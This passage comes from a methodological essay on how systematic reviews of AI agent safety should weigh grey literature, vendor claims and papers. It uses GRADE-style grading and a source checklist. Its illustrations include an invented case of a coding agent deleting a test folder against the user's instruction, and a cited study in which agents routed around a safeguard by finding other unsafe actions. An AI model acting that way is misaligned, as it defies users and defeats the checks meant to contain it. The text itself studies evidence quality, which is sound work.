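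Suppose a company publishes a post-mortem on its website and a user describes the same failure on an issue tracker. If the subject fits all four reviews, the rules would treat the two documents like this:

| Review | Post-mortem | Issue thread |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded |
| Shahriar and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dantas and colleagues | Format allowed, but the search would probably miss it | Format allowed, but the search would probably miss it |
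| Yang and colleagues | In the main set if it has ten citations | Almost certainly outside the main set |

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases that mainly cover academic work. *On using grey literature and google scholar in systematic literature reviews* (2020) reports that one of them, Google Scholar, found 96 percent of the studies used in a set of software engineering reviews. Most of the studies it missed were grey literature. A rule that admits practitioner sources makes little difference if reviewers don't search where practitioners publish.

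Practitioners' findings can still enter a strict review after an academic has written about them. Shahriar and colleagues cite Reddy and Gujral's case study of EchoLeak, which draws mainly on a blog post by Aim Security. The post itself wouldn't qualify for the review, so readers may think the vendor's details come from academic research. This route also takes time. Nie and colleagues stopped their search in March 2026, a month before the PocketOS deletion and four months before the Hugging Face break-in.

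Strict rules can also give a misleading picture of products. Nie and colleagues conclude that researchers have built agents that can act, but not agents with properly limited powers. That may be true of the security agents in their 100 papers, but it would be wrong for coding products, since most of those that Wang, Li and Tian examined had settings that limit an agent's reach.

Other reviews have tried compromises. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) required 20 citations for preprints up to the end of 2024, but not for newer ones, which had had too little time to collect any. Citations measure attention better than accuracy, so this kind of threshold favours famous work. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) includes preprints and lab reports but excludes product announcements "without stable technical substance". The distinction is sensible, though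 two reviewers could disagree about what counts as substance.

*Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) excluded 52 preprints and unreviewed reports, but used blogs and white papers to check that the peer-reviewed work wasn't lagging behind. Such a check can reveal a missing topic, but the findings in those blogs and white papers stay out of the review. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing papers that weren't peer-reviewed would not change its top-level categories. This is weak evidence that exclusion does no harm, because a review can keep all its categories and still lose important findings. The test also covered only papers, not forum posts or post-mortems.

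### A method for including grey literature

Software engineers have a detailed method for multivocal reviews, which combine papers with grey literature. In *Guidelines for including grey literature and conducting multivocal literature reviews*, Garousi, Felderer and Mäntylä (2017) begin with seven yes-or-no questions. These include whether the papers are too few or too weak, whether the context affects the results, and whether practitioners write a lot about the subject. A "yes" to any of the seven suggests including grey literature.

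Garousi and colleagues acknowledge that the answer to the question about context would almost always be "yes" in software engineering, so the test rarely excludes grey literature. The number of "yes" answers is more informative. They advise against including grey literature in reviews of mature, mainly academic subjects, such as the mathematics of proving programs correct. Grey literature is much better suited to reviews of the safety of deployed AI, since practitioners often write about the subject and papers contain little about deployment.

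Reviewers can use ordinary search engines, look through specialist sites, follow links between pages, and ask people directly. Garousi and colleagues recommend first doing an informal search for synonyms. This would help when a subject has two names, such as "package hallucination" and "slopsquatting".

A web search can return too many results to read, so the guidelines allow reviewers to stop when new sources add no new ideas, after a fixed number of results, or when they have extracted all the evidence. For an earlier review of which software tests to automate, Google returned 1,330,000 results. The reviewers read the first 100 and continued only if the last page they read still contained something relevant.

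The first two rules could work badly for AI safety. Vendors often repeat one another, so reviewers may stop seeing new ideas long before they reach an obscure thread about an unusual failure. Companies also work to appear high in search results, so the first 100 results may contain more marketing than the next 100.

The guidelines then score each source on 20 questions, usually with one point for each favourable answer. The questions cover matters such as the author's expertise, the method, the date and any vested interest. Garousi and colleagues tried the checklist on five sources about test automation, which scored between 12 and 19. They suggest 10 as a possible cut-off, so all five would pass, including an undated blog post with no references, which scored 13.

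Vested interest directly affects the score on only one of the 20 questions, and all five sources got that point, including a white paper from a consulting company. White papers also get a full point for their format, while blog posts get none, so a company could gain a point by publishing its marketing as a white paper.

### The case against blogs

Kitchenham, Madeyski and Budgen (2023), in *How Should Software Engineering Secondary Studies Include Grey Material?*, object to treating blogs as studies. They accept theses, technical reports, white papers and preprints, which libraries and archives tend to preserve. They would accept a blog post only if it described a well-conducted investigation that wasn't formally published elsewhere and was likely to remain available. Most posts don't give enough detail about their methods for readers to judge the evidence.

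They also worry about repetition. The review of test automation found similar return-on-investment graphs in two sources. If one author copied the other, counting both would make one piece of evidence look like two. Vendors' retellings of OWASP's "defence effect" create the same problem.

Kitchenham and colleagues would therefore treat a survey of blogs like a set of interviews. They would count a survey of 50 posts as one study of what the writers think, rather than as 50 studies of whether the writers are right. Al Hasan and Biswas's collection of issues is likewise one study with a stated method.

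When blogs and a review of studies disagree, Kitchenham and colleagues would trust the review but look for differences in context that might explain the conflict. They recommend studying subjects that only blogs mention, and suggest that subjects only papers mention may not matter much to industry. Preferring the studies is reasonable when the blogs and the studies describe the same thing, but in AI they often don't, as Al Hasan and Biswas found when they compared papers with users' reports.

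Kitchenham and colleagues also hold academic work to a demanding standard. They think a review should make recommendations for industry practice only if it includes rigorous field studies or large, realistic tests. A review based entirely on small laboratory experiments would not qualify, even if every paper in it had passed peer review.

Reviewers need recent practitioner reports to learn what is going wrong, even though they will have to sort through advertising and copied material. To judge which of two defences works better, they need controlled comparisons, which forum posts almost never provide. One review can do both if it keeps the two kinds of evidence separate and tells readers which kind supports each conclusion.

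### Grading the evidence for each claim

Medical reviewers have a grading system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They use it to rate the evidence for each claim as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are biased, disagree with one another, include too few people, or involve different patients or treatments from those in the claim. They also lower it if unfavourable results have probably gone unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational evidence, for example when the effect is very large.

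Dantas and colleagues applied GRADE to nine claims about AI agents. They rated two as moderate certainty and seven as very low, mainly because each of the seven depended on one or two studies in narrow settings. The result they consider most consequential comes from a single study of agents that carry out transactions. A safeguard blocked 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly, and they often found another unsafe way to do the task. Because this is only one study, a company can't assume its own agent would produce the same figures.

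*Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of a technology company, uses a simpler scale for AI programming tools. A demonstration shows only that something is possible. A controlled benchmark supports comparisons under its own conditions, and tests in real code repositories support claims about the projects tested. Claims about deployment need records from actual use, including costs and incidents. On this scale, most tests of guardrails are benchmarks and can't establish that a guardrail reduces harm in a product.

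GRADE was designed mainly for questions about how well treatments work, and it fits reports of single incidents badly. A shorter checklist can cover claims about single events as well as claims about rates:

- **Author:** Was the writer in a position to know?
- **Method:** How does the writer know, and can anyone else check?
- **Date:** When did it happen, and with which version of the software?
- **Interest:** What does the writer gain if people believe the claim?
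- **Fit:** Does the evidence cover the whole claim?

Reviewers shouldn't add up the answers, because an author's fame can't make up for a missing method. The sources below are invented but realistic, and three of them each support one claim much better than another claim.

| Invented source | Claim | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post with a command log | A coding agent deleted a test folder after the user told it not to | Moderate |
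| The same post | The agent does this "constantly" | Very low |
| Vendor's white paper | A guardrail blocks 99.2 percent of prompt injections | Very low |
| Merged code change with a test | A filter now removes every copy of an account number | High |
| The same change | Products that use the filter leak less data | Very low |
| Post-mortem confirmed by an outsider | A caching fault made an agent send 212 invoices to the wrong customers | High |
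| The same post-mortem | Agents at other companies often do this | Very low |

The forum user is anonymous and has nothing obvious to sell. They saw the deletion themselves and give the date, the model version and a full log. The grade is moderate rather than higher because the log could be edited or incomplete and nobody else has reproduced the failure. Without the log, the grade would be low. The user also says the failure happens "constantly" but doesn't say out of how many attempts.

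The vendor knows its product well but profits from the claim. The white paper doesn't describe the attacks or give the share of legitimate requests that the guardrail blocked. The choice of attacks can greatly affect the result, as it probably did for Protect AI's detector. If the vendor published its test data and false positives, the grade could rise to moderate, and it could rise further if an independent group repeated the test.

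The 20-question checklist would favor the vendor. A dated white paper from a reputable company could earn four points for authority, three for having a clear aim, question and subject, one for its date, two for novelty and one for its format. That makes 11, enough to pass a cut-off of 10 with no method and no data. The anonymous forum post might get only 9.5, because it would earn nothing for authority. Another scorer could give either source a point or two more or less, but if the white paper can pass while the forum post fails, the total is a poor guide to what to believe.

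The code change gets a high grade because nobody has to trust the developer. Anyone can run the test and see that it fails on the old version and passes on the new one. But the test covers only the account numbers its writer thought of, and it can't show whether any product uses the filter.

In the post-mortem, the company admits an embarrassing mistake. The outsider examined the original logs, restored the old settings and reproduced the fault. This is good evidence for the event and its cause. If the outsider had only read the company's account and found it convincing, the grade would be moderate. It also matters who chose the logs and who could edit the outsider's report, as with METR's investigation at OpenAI.

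### Papers under the same checklist

Peer-reviewed papers usually describe their methods better than forum posts do, but they often fail the question about versions. The 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues checked had these nine problems:

| Pitfall | Papers affected throughout | All affected papers, including partial and likely cases |
|---|---|---|
| Too little detail to identify the exact model | 53 | 62 |
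| Test data that may have been in the training data | 15 | 47 |
| Conclusions about models the researchers didn't test | 14 | 34 |
| Inputs too long for the model, so part is lost | 14 | 24 |
| One fixed or vague prompt for every test | 13 | 23 |
| A model that relies on clues unrelated to the task | 4 | 22 |
| Training data from the internet with no safety check | 3 | 20 |
| Labels from a language model that nobody checked | 8 | 15 |
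| Training on text that other models wrote | 10 | At least 10 |

None of the 62 papers with unclear model details discussed the problem. To test its effect, Evertz and colleagues repeated a hate speech detection study that had named its model only as "GPT-4". One version of GPT-4 caught 82 percent of the hateful posts and another caught 41 percent. In a separate test, attackers extracted a secret from one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 4.6 percent of attempts and from another in 16.1 percent.

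They also found that including 20 percent of the test data in a model's training raised its score for finding security flaws by about 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. That increase could make an ordinary method look like an advance.

Suppose a paper reports that a defence stopped 95 percent of 1,000 attacks on "GPT-4", and the researchers publish their code and data. The method is clear, but the paper doesn't say which version of GPT-4 was used, so nobody can be sure of testing the same model. The result deserves a moderate grade, or a low one as evidence about a product that uses a newer model. The forum post about the deleted folder did better on this point because it named the version.

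Papers can also contain ordinary mistakes, as *Chasing Shadows* does. It gives the share of papers with unchecked labels throughout as 15.3 percent, but its count of eight papers is 11.1 percent of 72. It puts possible leaks of test data at 65 percent of papers in one place and 57 percent in another. The table above uses the counts.

Reviews need checking too, because a formal search of academic databases may still miss many suitable papers. One member of Dantas's team chose the 38 studies, and the team didn't keep the individual screening records. When the team repeated the search four months later, it returned 37 records, only 13 of which were among the original 38. Three reviewers also agreed on ten suitable papers that the first search could have found but had missed. The team disclosed all of this.

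### Pages that disappear or change

A grade is hard to check if the source is no longer available. The 2016 review of test automation cited 46 web articles and white papers. On 25 May 2021, Kitchenham and Madeyski could open only 19. They recovered 14 more through the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found another at a new address. They could not find the remaining 12, about a quarter of the total. The link to the consulting company's white paper was already broken when Garousi and colleagues scored it, but they still gave it 16 points out of 20.

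Pages that change, such as Willison's first post on prompt injection, can cause as much confusion as pages that disappear. A reviewer who cites only the web address can't show which version supported a claim.

Reviewers can avoid most of this by saving a dated copy of each page when they read it and citing the copy's address. For code, they can cite the commit identifier, which specifies one exact version of a project's files. Kitchenham and colleagues warn that archiving may conflict with copyright or with a person's wish to have an old post removed. An unchecked accusation can also look more credible when an academic paper quotes it. A reviewer who archives an angry post about a named company should therefore look for the company's reply and save that too.
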